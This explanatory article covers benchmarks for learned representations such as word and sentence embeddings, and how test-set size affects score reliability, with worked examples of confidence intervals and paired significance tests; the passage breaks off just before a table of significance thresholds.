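# Test set size and the reliability of benchmarks for learned representations

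## How are learned representations tested?

A learned representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a word, sentence, image or other input. The model is trained to give similar lists to inputs with similar meanings. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, turns a text, picture, sound clip or video into 768 numbers (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, *EmbeddingGemma 2*, 2026). The lists are mostly used by other programs. A search engine compares the list for a query with the lists for its documents and returns the documents whose lists are closest. A program that sorts customer complaints can take each complaint's list as input instead of the raw text.

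Representations are hard to compare directly because their value depends on what somebody later builds on them. A spam filter, by contrast, can be judged by the share of e-mails it sorts correctly. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) described the lack of a clear objective as a difference between the field and ordinary classification, and one of their marks of a good representation is that it works well as input to a later predictor. In practice, researchers therefore compare representations on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, plus a rule that turns a model's results into a score. A test item is whatever the rule scores as one unit, such as a word pair or a search query. Some well-known tests have 30 items and others have nearly 20,000.

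### Word similarity

The word-similarity test goes back to 1965, when Rubenstein and Goodenough collected human ratings for 65 pairs of words. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, describe the modern procedure (before criticising it at length). The experimenter first measures how close the model places the two words of each pair, using the cosine of their vectors:

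$$\text{cosine}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a toy model gave *money* the vector (3, 4) and *cash* the vector (4, 3), the sum of the products would be 12 + 12 = 24, each length would be 5, and the cosine would be 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

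Next comes the Spearman correlation, which measures the agreement between two orderings of the same items on a scale from -1 to 1. Here one ordering sorts the pairs by cosine and the other sorts them by human rating. Only the order matters, so a model whose cosines all fall between 0.90 and 0.95 can still get a perfect score. For $n$ pairs without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

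where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$.

Five pairs are enough to do this by hand. The human ratings below are from the WordSim-353 test set, on a scale from 0 to 10. The cosines are invented for the example.

| Pair | Human rating | Human rank | Cosine | Model rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| money / cash | 9.15 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| love / sex | 6.77 | 2 | 0.58 | 3 | 1 |
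| lad / brother | 4.46 | 3 | 0.64 | 2 | 1 |
| development / issue | 3.97 | 4 | 0.15 | 5 | 1 |
| stock / jaguar | 0.92 | 5 | 0.22 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 4)/(5 \times 24) = 0.8$. The model's ranking differs from the raters' only by two swaps, each between pairs with adjacent ranks.

Real word-similarity sets are larger than this, though some not by much. Bakarov (2018), in *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods*, lists 14 of them. The classic ones are:

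| Set | Year | Word pairs | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-30 | 1991 | 30 | similarity (the pairs are a subset of RG-65) |
| RG-65 | 1965 | 65 | similarity |
| WordSim-353 | 2001 | 353 | similarity, under instructions that let in association |
| SimLex-999 | 2014 | 999 | similarity as distinct from association |
| Rare Words (RW) | 2013 | 2,034 | similarity, for low-frequency words |
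| MEN | 2012 | 3,000 | relatedness |
| SimVerb-3500 | 2016 | 3,500 | similarity, for verbs |

Later sets were built partly because the earlier ones were small. *SimVerb-3500* (2016) makes this objection to RG-65 and WordSim-353, and adds that only 222 of the 999 pairs in SimLex-999 are verb pairs, so a model's verb score on SimLex-999 is based on just 222 items.

### Analogies, sentences, searches and labels

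Analogy tests became popular with word2vec, a family of word-embedding models that Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues presented in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). A typical question is "*big* is to *biggest* as *small* is to what?" The experimenter computes vector(*biggest*) − vector(*big*) + vector(*small*), then finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, excluding the three words in the question. The metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. An answer must match the expected word exactly, so a synonym counts as an error.

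The set has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, which makes it far larger than any word-similarity set in the table. Its effective size is somewhat smaller than the total, though, because about 2,500 of the questions test only 68 facts. Mikolov and colleagues made these questions by taking 68 American cities with their states and combining them two at a time at random.

Tests of sentence similarity work like tests of word similarity. The experimenter computes the cosine between the vectors for each pair of sentences, then computes Spearman's correlation between the cosines and human ratings. Stekel's *MTEB-BR* (2026) presents a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark that includes one such test, with 2,000 sentence pairs.

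In a retrieval test the model embeds a set of queries and a collection of documents, and the cosine between query and document decides the order of the search results. The usual metric is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results:

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the document in place $i$, and $Z$ is the sum's value under the best possible ordering. A query with a single relevant document scores 1 if that document comes first, $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$ if it comes third, and 0 if it comes eleventh. The test score is the average over all queries.

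The size of a retrieval test is easy to misjudge because the test items are the queries, and the document collection can be very large. Quati, one of the retrieval tasks in Stekel's benchmark, has 50,000 documents but only 50 queries, so it counts as a 50-item test when judging how much its score can vary.

Classification tests add a training step. The experimenter embeds a set of labelled texts, trains a small classifier on the embeddings without changing them, and measures how accurately it labels new texts. The classifier is called a probe because it shows what information can be read out of the fixed representation. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) uses logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The score depends on two samples, the texts that train the probe and the texts that test it. HateBR,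 a Portuguese hate-speech set, has 5,600 training texts and 1,400 test texts.

### Suites

None of these tests can replace the others. When Muennighoff and colleagues tested 33 models on 58 datasets, no method performed best on every kind of task. SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model, did well on sentence similarity but badly on clustering and retrieval. Their benchmark, MTEB (the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), is a suite, meaning a collection of datasets whose scores are averaged or otherwise combined.

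Suites have since become the normal way to compare embeddings, and they have grown. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gathered more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and drew smaller benchmarks from them, including an English one with 41 tasks. *BidirLM* (2026) uses two suites related to MTEB, MIEB(lite) with 51 image tasks and MAEB with 30 audio tasks. RTEB, which appears in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026), tests retrieval in specialised fields such as law and finance. Schechter Vera and colleagues reported results for EmbeddingGemma 2 on seven suites covering text, code, images, video, documents, speech and other sounds.

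Small tests are still in use, even though suites now include many datasets. A suite's average can combine scores from one dataset with thousands of items and another with a few dozen. Stekel's 22 tasks, for example, range from 50 items to 5,208. Whether averaging makes up for the small tests is a separate question.

### The items are a sample

Removing *money / cash* from the five pairs above would lower the model's score from 0.8 to 0.6, even though its vectors would be unchanged.

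The choice of test items is usually somewhat arbitrary, and sometimes it is random. For *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) started from about 72,000 word pairs that people had produced in a free-association experiment. After filtering the pool, they sampled 900 pairs, fixing in advance the numbers of nouns, verbs and adjectives and balancing abstract words against concrete ones. The other 99 pairs were random combinations of unassociated words. Another draw under the same rules would have produced a different but equally legitimate SimLex-999, and each model would have scored slightly differently on it. Enevoldsen and colleagues likewise kept a random 1,000 queries from each retrieval set that had more.

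*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out a general framework that treats test items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The benchmark score estimates the average score over that population, which is what the researcher wants to know. The paper concerns language models, but the statistics also apply to learned representations.

The standard error measures the typical distance between the estimate and the population value. For an average of $n$ independent item scores $s_i$ it is

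$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}}$$

and when each item is simply right or wrong, with a share $p$ right, this becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A 95% confidence interval is then the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 95% describes the method: if researchers drew new test sets again and again and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population value.

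Stekel's classification sets include one of fact-checked claims, with 259 test texts, and one of toxic language, with 5,208. If a probe labels 70% of the texts correctly in each, the standard error on the smaller set is 2.8 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 64.4% to 75.6%. On the larger set, the interval runs from 68.8% to 71.2%. The larger set has about twenty times as many texts, but its interval is only about four and a half times narrower, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts.

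This formula works for averages, but a Spearman correlation isn't an average of separate item scores, so researchers often use the bootstrap instead. From a set of 353 word pairs, the researcher draws 353 at random with replacement and computes the correlation again. Some pairs turn up more than once in a draw and others not at all. After many redraws, the middle 95% of the results serves as the confidence interval. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, uses 500 redraws for statistics without a convenient formula, and Stekel uses 10,000. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many items, which seems right, since the formula gives the same answer with less work.

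One might object that there is no larger population, since nobody drew the pairs in WordSim-353 at random from one, and a reader may only care how models do on those 353 pairs. This position is coherent. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of items, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

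A fixed embedding model gives the same cosine for the same pair every time, so its score on those 353 pairs has no sampling error. But people usually cite the score as evidence that the model represents word meaning well, which is a claim about pairs outside the set, and as an estimate of performance on those other pairs, the score does have sampling error. The formulas for this error assume that the pairs were drawn at random, which is an idealisation. If the designers picked items by hand or favoured certain kinds of word, the formulas don't account for the resulting bias.

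### Reliability and validity

Sampling error affects a test's reliability, which is how far a score or ranking would repeat with a different sample of the same kind of items. Some papers also use "reliability" to mean agreement among the human raters. Hill and colleagues, for example, found an average correlation between raters of 0.67 on SimLex-999 and 0.61 on WordSim-353. Validity is how far a test measures what its users think it measures, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't improve it.

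WordSim-353 is the standard example of a test with a flaw that more pairs would not fix. Its raters gave *coffee* and *cup* a 6.8 for similarity, higher than *car* and *train*, although a car is much more like a train than coffee is like a cup. The instructions asked for similarity, but their wording also covered association, and Hill and colleagues argue that the ratings reflect association. A set of 353,000 pairs with the same instructions would give each model a very precise score, but would still penalise a model for placing *coffee* far from *cup*. RG-65 has roughly the opposite problem, because its raters did judge similarity of meaning but it has only 65 pairs.

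## How much does a score change when the test items change?

A probe that labels 70% of 200 test texts correctly has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, by the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The standard error would be 6.5 points with 50 texts and 1.6 with 800. Halving it always takes four times as many items. If one item's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the items are independent, their variances add up, so the total over $n$ items has variance $n\sigma^2$ and typically differs from its expected value by $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The average is the total divided by $n$, so it typically differs from its expected value by $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Adding items therefore helps most when the test is small. Going from 50 texts to 200 takes 3.2 points off the standard error, and the next 600 texts take off only 1.6.

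A model's accuracy affects the standard error less than the number of texts does. On 100 texts, the standard error is 5 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right and 3 points for one that gets 90% right.

A Spearman correlation is harder to handle, because each pair's rank depends on all the other pairs. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed an approximation that leads to

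$$\text{SE}(\rho)\approx(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}$$

The root is the standard error on the scale $z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, which stretches the range from -1 to 1 over the whole number line. The statistician R. A. Fisher introduced this scale for ordinary correlations. The factor $1-\rho^2$ converts the error back to the original scale, where it is smaller for high correlations than for low ones.

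Bonett and Wright tested their approximation on 20,000 simulated samples per setting, with 20 to 200 items and correlations from 0.1 to 0.95. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 94.0% and 95.8% of the time. With an older constant, that figure fell as low as 89.5%. The simulated data followed a bivariate normal distribution. The result also holds for data that an order-preserving rescaling would make bivariate normal, but word pairs may not meet even this condition. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, object to approximations of this kind because of this distributional assumption, and cite earlier work that found them inaccurate. The formula is therefore worth checking against real word pairs.

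### One model, five test sets

In *A critique of word similarity*, Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues (2016) trained one word2vec model on a 2011 copy of the English Wikipedia and scored it on five word-similarity sets. They then resampled each set 500 times with replacement and scored the same vectors on every resample. For comparison, the last column below applies Bonett and Wright's formula to each set's mean correlation and number of pairs.

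| Test set | Pairs | Mean ρ | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-30 | 30 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.107 |
| RG-65 | 65 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.069 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.035 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.029 |
| MEN | 3,000 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.011 |

The formula's estimates are close to the measured values. The largest error is on MC-30, where the formula gives 0.107 instead of the measured 0.12. MEN has a hundred times as many pairs as MC-30 and a standard error about a tenth as large, which is consistent with the square-root rule.

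SimLex-999 has almost three times as many pairs as WordSim-353, yet its standard error is only about 15% smaller. Word2vec scores just 0.31 on SimLex-999, and the factor $1-\rho^2$ makes the standard error larger when the score is lower. If word2vec had scored 0.64 on SimLex-999, as it did on WordSim-353, the formula would give a standard error of 0.021. Two test sets of the same size can therefore differ in precision for the same model.

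Batchkarov and colleagues also scored a set of vectors filled with random numbers, which contain no information about meaning at all.

| Test set | Mean ρ | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-30 | -0.01 | 0.19 | -0.53 | 0.55 | 0.192 |
| RG-65 | 0.08 | 0.11 | -0.28 | 0.41 | 0.126 |
| WordSim-353 | -0.08 | 0.05 | -0.24 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.01 | 0.03 | -0.09 | 0.12 | 0.032 |
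| MEN | -0.02 | 0.02 | -0.08 | 0.04 | 0.018 |

The random vectors' highest score in 500 redraws of MC-30 was 0.55, which would look respectable in a results table. The largest of 500 draws from a normal distribution usually lies about three standard deviations above the mean, which here would be 0.56. A single test of random vectors on 30 pairs would rarely produce a score that high. However, the random vectors' highest score was above the trained model's lowest, which was 0.29.

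On RG-65 the two ranges no longer overlap, so 65 pairs are enough to distinguish a trained model from random scores. Developers usually need to detect smaller differences. When the paper appeared, the newly proposed Swivel embeddings differed from word2vec by less than 0.02 on each of the three larger sets, which is about the size of the standard errors in the first table. However, comparing two models scored on the same pairs requires a significance test that accounts for the shared pairs.

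The standard deviations reflect only the variation from the choice of word pairs. Batchkarov and colleagues used a single training run, and retraining word2vec from another random starting point would add more variation.

### A test that MC-30 and RG-65 "failed"

The same paper proposed a sanity check for word-similarity sets. On a useful set, a damaged model should score lower than the intact one. To damage their vectors, the researchers added a random number between $-a$ and $a$ to every entry and raised $a$ from 0 to 3, which is a lot of noise for vectors with an average length of 2.4. As the noise grew, the correlation on MEN fell towards zero. WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 behaved similarly, with more scatter. On MC-30 and RG-65 the correlation sometimes rose, and Batchkarov and colleagues concluded that both sets "fail the sanity check".

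Le (2017), in *A Critique of a Critique of Word Similarity Datasets*, disagreed. The original paper doesn't report how many times its authors drew the noise at each level. Le built synthetic datasets of the same sizes as the real ones and began with five draws, which produced a graph very similar to the original, including its bumps. With more draws, the curves for the two small sets became smoother and moved towards the curve for MEN. At 500 draws, the MC-sized set gave a curve that fell throughout in some runs, and the RG-sized set did so in others. Le called the test unstable and argued that it seems to reflect only the size of the dataset.

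Le is right about the verdict, because a result that depends on how many times the experimenter drew the noise isn't a property of the test set. Small size alone is enough to produce the failure, since synthetic data have no rare words or confusing instructions. Le did not run the real pairs, so MC-30 and RG-65 could have other faults too, but the noise test gives no evidence of any.

Batchkarov and colleagues are right about the practical danger, though. Drawing the noise 500 times averages away the luck in the noise but keeps the same 30 word pairs, and it is only possible in a simulation. A researcher with two finished models gets one score for each, and on 30 pairs the worse model can easily score higher. Le doesn't dispute this, and opens by calling it obvious that small datasets are unreliable. The noise test is then just a less direct way of showing what the standard deviations in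 the first table already show.

### Why the usual interval fails on small tests

The standard 95% interval, a score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages over many independent items approximately follow a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the single items. With few items, this approximation can be poor. The standard error can also be inaccurate, because the researcher estimates it from the same score, which may be too high or too low by chance.

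A model whose true accuracy is 95% has a probability of $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of getting every item right on a 20-item test. The estimated standard error is then $\sqrt{1\times0/20}=0$, so the interval has no width and excludes the true accuracy. At scores of 85%, 90% and 95%, the interval extends above 100%, which is impossible for an accuracy.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults on a real 20-question test of language models. In their simulations, with true accuracies drawn evenly between 0 and 100%, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that textbook rules for when the standard interval is safe can't be trusted. The interval's coverage is erratic, and remains so at larger sample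 sizes than people had assumed.

The bootstrap is unreliable for accuracy on a small test. If the model got all 20 items right, every redraw also has 20 right answers, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares the bootstrap with the Wilson interval (1927). The table shows how often each nominal 95% interval contained the true value for right-or-wrong scores.

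| Items | Bootstrap | Bootstrap, real evaluation data | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 85.5% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

The bootstrap did much better on real evaluation data, where only minor problems remained by 80 items. At 15 items, its intervals were too narrow on both kinds of data.

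### Intervals that hold up

Wilson's method avoids the zero-width problem by not estimating the standard error from the observed score. It tries out every possible true accuracy $p$, computes the standard error that $p$ would imply, and keeps each $p$ that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed score $\hat p$. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives, with $z=1.96$,

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

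For 20 right answers out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. It includes true accuracies of both 85% and 95%, which seems reasonable for a test of only 20 items.

A Bayesian interval gives nearly the same result by a different method. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the researcher believes before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all accuracies as equally likely and the model gets $s$ of $n$ items right, the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.

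Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single accuracy, and both did well in their simulations. The main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval because it drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. When they simulated models that mostly did well or mostly did badly, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the standard ones.

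Wilson's interval can also miss its target coverage. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports coverage as low as 89% for 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%, although coverage was within 2.5 points of the target in most settings. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one with a slightly different prior when $n$ is small.

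The choice between Wilson's interval and the standard one matters little once a test has a few hundred items and the score isn't extreme. For an accuracy of 70% on the 259 Brazilian fact-checked claims, Wilson's interval runs from 64.2% to 75.3%, and both ends are within half a percentage point of the standard interval's.

To get a 95% confidence interval for a Spearman correlation, researchers can convert $\rho$ to Fisher's $z$, add and subtract 1.96 times $\sqrt{(1+\rho^2/2)/(n-3)}$, and convert both limits back. For word2vec's 0.71 on MC-30, this gives an interval from 0.43 to 0.86. Simply taking 0.71 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives 0.50 to 0.92, and both limits are too high. Correlations near 1 have more room to fall than to rise. The redraws of MC-30 are also asymmetric, with a lowest score 0.42 below the mean and a highest score 0.24 above it.

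Non-normal data are still a concern on Fisher's scale. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) prefers the bootstrap for this reason. Pohle and colleagues instead estimate the variance from the data without assuming normality, but still advise using Fisher's scale when the correlation is close to 1 or -1. For word-similarity tests, the choice probably makes little difference, because the formula closely matched the redraws.

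### When items are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that items are drawn independently. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when they aren't, using school mathematics problems given to a language model. Each problem was a variant of a template, with different names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points, and standard 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

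The classical correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of items per source and $r$ is the correlation between the scores of items from the same source. Qiu estimated $r$ at 0.74, so the multiplier is $1+9\times0.74=7.66$, and the 100 problems have an effective sample size of about 13, meaning they carry about as much information as 13 independent problems. Embedding tests have the same weakness wherever items share material, as the word2vec analogy questions about American cities do, though $r$ will differ between tests.

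### Human scores on 20 to 50 items

Small samples are hard to avoid when people have to complete the test items. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared humans with 13 embedding models on 16 datasets from MTEB, covering 26 combinations of task and language. One or two annotators completed 20 to 50 items in each combination, and the models were tested on the same items. The humans averaged 77.6 and the best model averaged 80.1.

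El Assadi and colleagues chose sensible intervals, Wilson's for accuracies and Fisher's for correlations. Some of the results are:

| Task | Items | Human score | 95% interval | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, English | 48 | 45.8 | 32.6 to 59.7 | 75.4 |
| Sentiment, Arabic | 40 | 95.0 | 83.5 to 98.6 | 77.5 |
| Sentiment, Norwegian | 40 | 85.0 | 70.9 to 92.9 | 75.0 |
| Sentence similarity, Russian | 30 | 58.7 | 28.8 to 78.2 | 69.5 |
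| Reranking (Core17), English | 20 | 85.2 | 83.6 to 86.8 | 98.8 |

Large gaps are still detectable with only 40 or 48 items, as the rows for emotion and Arabic sentiment show. In Norwegian, the human annotator beat the best model by ten points, but the interval still includes the model's score. The Russian interval is almost 50 points wide, so it gives very little information about how well people do on that task. It is also slightly too narrow, because its limits match those given by the constant for an ordinary Pearson correlation. Bonett and Wright's constant for Spearman would widen the interval to 26–79.

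The last row is odd because the smallest test has by far the narrowest interval. For clustering and reranking (sorting search results by relevance), El Assadi and colleagues used the range between the annotators' scores as the interval when a task had two annotators. They call this range conservative, but it shows only how much two people differ on the same 20 queries, not how much both scores would change with 20 other queries.

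This affects one of the paper's main results. El Assadi and colleagues count a difference as significant when the best model's score lies outside the human interval, as it does in 14 of the 26 combinations. Seven of those 14 results depend on annotator ranges. Four of the seven are reranking tests, which can be roughly checked with Wilson's formula, though its intervals are probably too wide because graded scores between 0 and 1 vary less than plain hits and misses. Three of the four results hold, including Core17, where the interval becomes 64 to 95 and the best model scores 98.8. On the English Wikipedia test, which has 30 queries, the interval grows to 65 to 92 and includes the best model's 90.6.

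## When is the gap between two representations more than noise?

A test that happens to contain many easy items raises the scores of both models that take it. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of this shared luck, so the gap between two models is often more precise than either score. If both scores have the standard error $s$, and the correlation between the two models' item scores is $r$, then

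$$\text{SE(gap)}=s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If two models' scores each have standard error $s$, the difference between them has standard error $1.41s$ when the scores are uncorrelated and $0.45s$ when their correlation is 0.9. A paired comparison, which compares two models item by item on the same test set, makes use of this correlation.

A common shortcut is to check whether the two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap. The intervals separate only when the gap exceeds $3.92s$, but a paired test needs a gap of only $1.96s$ if $r$ is 0.5, and $0.88s$ if $r$ is 0.9, so the shortcut misses many real differences. El Assadi and colleagues compared humans and models by checking whether the model's score fell outside the human interval. This requires a gap of about $1.96s$, which is right if $r$ is 0.5. If humans and models find different items hard, the rule is too lenient because it doesn't account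 for the uncertainty in the model's score.

Testing each result separately for significance doesn't show whether the two differ either. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, points out that with 120 observations a correlation of 0.180 differs significantly from zero and one of 0.179 does not. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, call it a common fallacy to conclude from such results that the two correlations differ from each other, and argue that researchers have to test the difference directly.

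### McNemar's test for accuracy

When every item is simply right or wrong, McNemar's test (1947) uses two counts: $b$, the number of items that only model A gets right, and $c$, the number that only model B gets right. The other items give no information about which model is better. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that $b+c$ tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real counts. With many disagreements, the difference is significant at the 5% level if $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ exceeds 3.84.

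In the invented example below, model A labels 70% of 200 texts correctly and model B labels 75% correctly. Their separate intervals, 63.6%–76.4% and 69.0%–81.0%, overlap widely.

| | Models with similar errors | Models with different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 135 | 110 |
| Only A right | 5 | 30 |
| Only B right | 15 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 20 |
| p-value | 0.04 | 0.28 |

Both columns have the same scores, and B leads by ten texts in each. But a split of 15 to 5 would be unusual for a fair coin, while a split of 40 to 30 would not. Published accuracies alone are therefore not enough to determine whether a gap is significant. Even if all the disagreements favour B, five give a p-value of only $2\times0.5^5=0.06$, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six, regardless of the size of the test set.

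In *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014) adjusted finished word vectors so that words linked in a dictionary or similar resource moved closer together. This raised the accuracy of a sentiment classifier by up to 1.4 points, or about 25 of the 1,821 test sentences, with p < 0.01 on McNemar's test. The gain would look like noise in an unpaired comparison, which would have a standard error of about 1.45 points at accuracies near 74%, typical of that paper. McNemar's test can give p < 0.01 for a gain this size only if the two classifiers disagreed on fewer than about 100 sentences, which is plausible because one set of vectors is an adjusted copy of the other.

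### Steiger's test for word similarity

A word-similarity score is a correlation, so there are no right and wrong items to count. Steiger's test (1980) compares two correlations that share a variable, in this case the human ratings. It uses each model's correlation with the ratings, $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$, and the correlation $r_{AB}$ between the two models' own similarity scores. After converting $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ to Fisher's scale as $z_A$ and $z_B$, the researcher computes

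$$z=(z_A-z_B)\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2-2c}},\qquad c=\frac{r_{AB}(1-2\bar\rho^2)-\tfrac12\bar\rho^2(1-2\bar\rho^2-r_{AB}^2)}{(1-\bar\rho^2)^2}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average of $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$. The quantity $c$ estimates how strongly the two models' scores would rise and fall together if researchers drew new word pairs. The more alike the models are, the larger $c$ is and the smaller the gap that counts as significant. A value of $z$ above 1.96 is significant on a two-sided test, which allows for a lead by either model. A one-sided test considers only a lead by the model that came out ahead, and requires 1.645.

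*Mined Semantic Analysis* (Shalaby and Zadrozny, 2015) presents MSA, a representation built from Wikipedia articles and their "See also" links, and applies the test to published models. On RG-65, MSA scored 0.86 and another model, ADW, scored 0.92, and the correlation between the two models was 0.78. On Fisher's scale the scores are 1.293 and 1.589, a difference of 0.296. The formula gives $c=0.385$, so $z=0.296\times\sqrt{62/1.23}=2.10$. The one-sided p-value is 0.018, close to the published 0.019, which was presumably computed from unrounded scores. Setting $c$ to zero, as if each model had its own 65 pairs, would give $z=1.65$, which is barely significant even on a one-sided test.

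Some of their other comparisons show how the gap and the number of pairs work together:

| Test set | Pairs | Higher score | Lower score | Model correlation | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-30 | 30 | ADW 0.90 | NASARI 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.025 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness part | 252 | MSA 0.71 | word2vec 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.019 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | MSA 0.73 | word2vec 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.218 |
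| MEN, test part | 1,000 | word2vec 0.79 | MSA 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.001 |

A lead of 0.04 on 1,000 pairs is stronger evidence than a lead of 0.10 on 30 pairs. Shalaby and Zadrozny tuned MSA on WordSim-353, which gives it an advantage in the two WordSim rows that Steiger's test doesn't correct for.

Steiger's formula also assumes ordinary correlations between normally distributed variables. Spearman correlations vary somewhat more, by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\rho^2/2}$ in Bonett and Wright's approximation. As a rough correction, dividing $z$ by this factor raises the p-value for ADW and MSA from 0.018 to about 0.04. García‐Pérez simulated ten tests, including Steiger's. Five had false-alarm rates far from the intended 5% even with normal data, and none of the other five was robust under every non-normal distribution in the study. In less extreme cases the choice of test may hardly matter. Diedenhofen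 and Musch's software runs all ten tests, and in their example with 291 people, the p-values from the nine tests that give one are between 0.0052 and 0.0061.

### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap works for almost any metric, including nDCG@10 and Spearman correlations. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) used it to compare neighbours in a ranking of 22 models on patent search. The procedure is:

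1. Draw as many queries as the test has, at random and with replacement.
2. Score both models on this same draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. Take the share of draws in which the lower-ranked model comes out ahead as the p-value.

This p-value is one-sided. The middle 95% of the recorded differences also gives a confidence interval for the gap.

Both models need to be scored on the same draw of queries. Suppose model B beats model A by 0.01 on every query, while the scores of both range from 0 to 1 across queries. Each model's average would vary a lot between draws, but B would lead by 0.01 in all of them. If each model had its own draw, the variation between draws would hide that lead.

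The paired bootstrap is unreliable on very small tests, for the same reason as the ordinary bootstrap. If A and B disagree on only three of 20 texts, and B is right on all three, then A can't score higher than B in any redraw. The bootstrap p-value is therefore 0, while McNemar's test gives a much more sensible 0.25 for the same three disagreements.

### The minimum required difference for significance

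All three tests need the models' results on each item, but papers often publish only the final scores. For such cases, Rastogi, Van Durme and Arora (2015), in *Multiview LSA*, proposed a threshold called the minimum required difference for significance (MRDS). It depends on the size of the test set, a significance level $p_0$ and an assumed upper limit $r$ on the correlation between the two models. If the models' correlation is below $r$ and the gap between their scores is below the MRDS, the p-value from Steiger's test should be above $p_0$.

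At $p_0=0.05$, the published thresholds include the following, in points (hundredths of a correlation):

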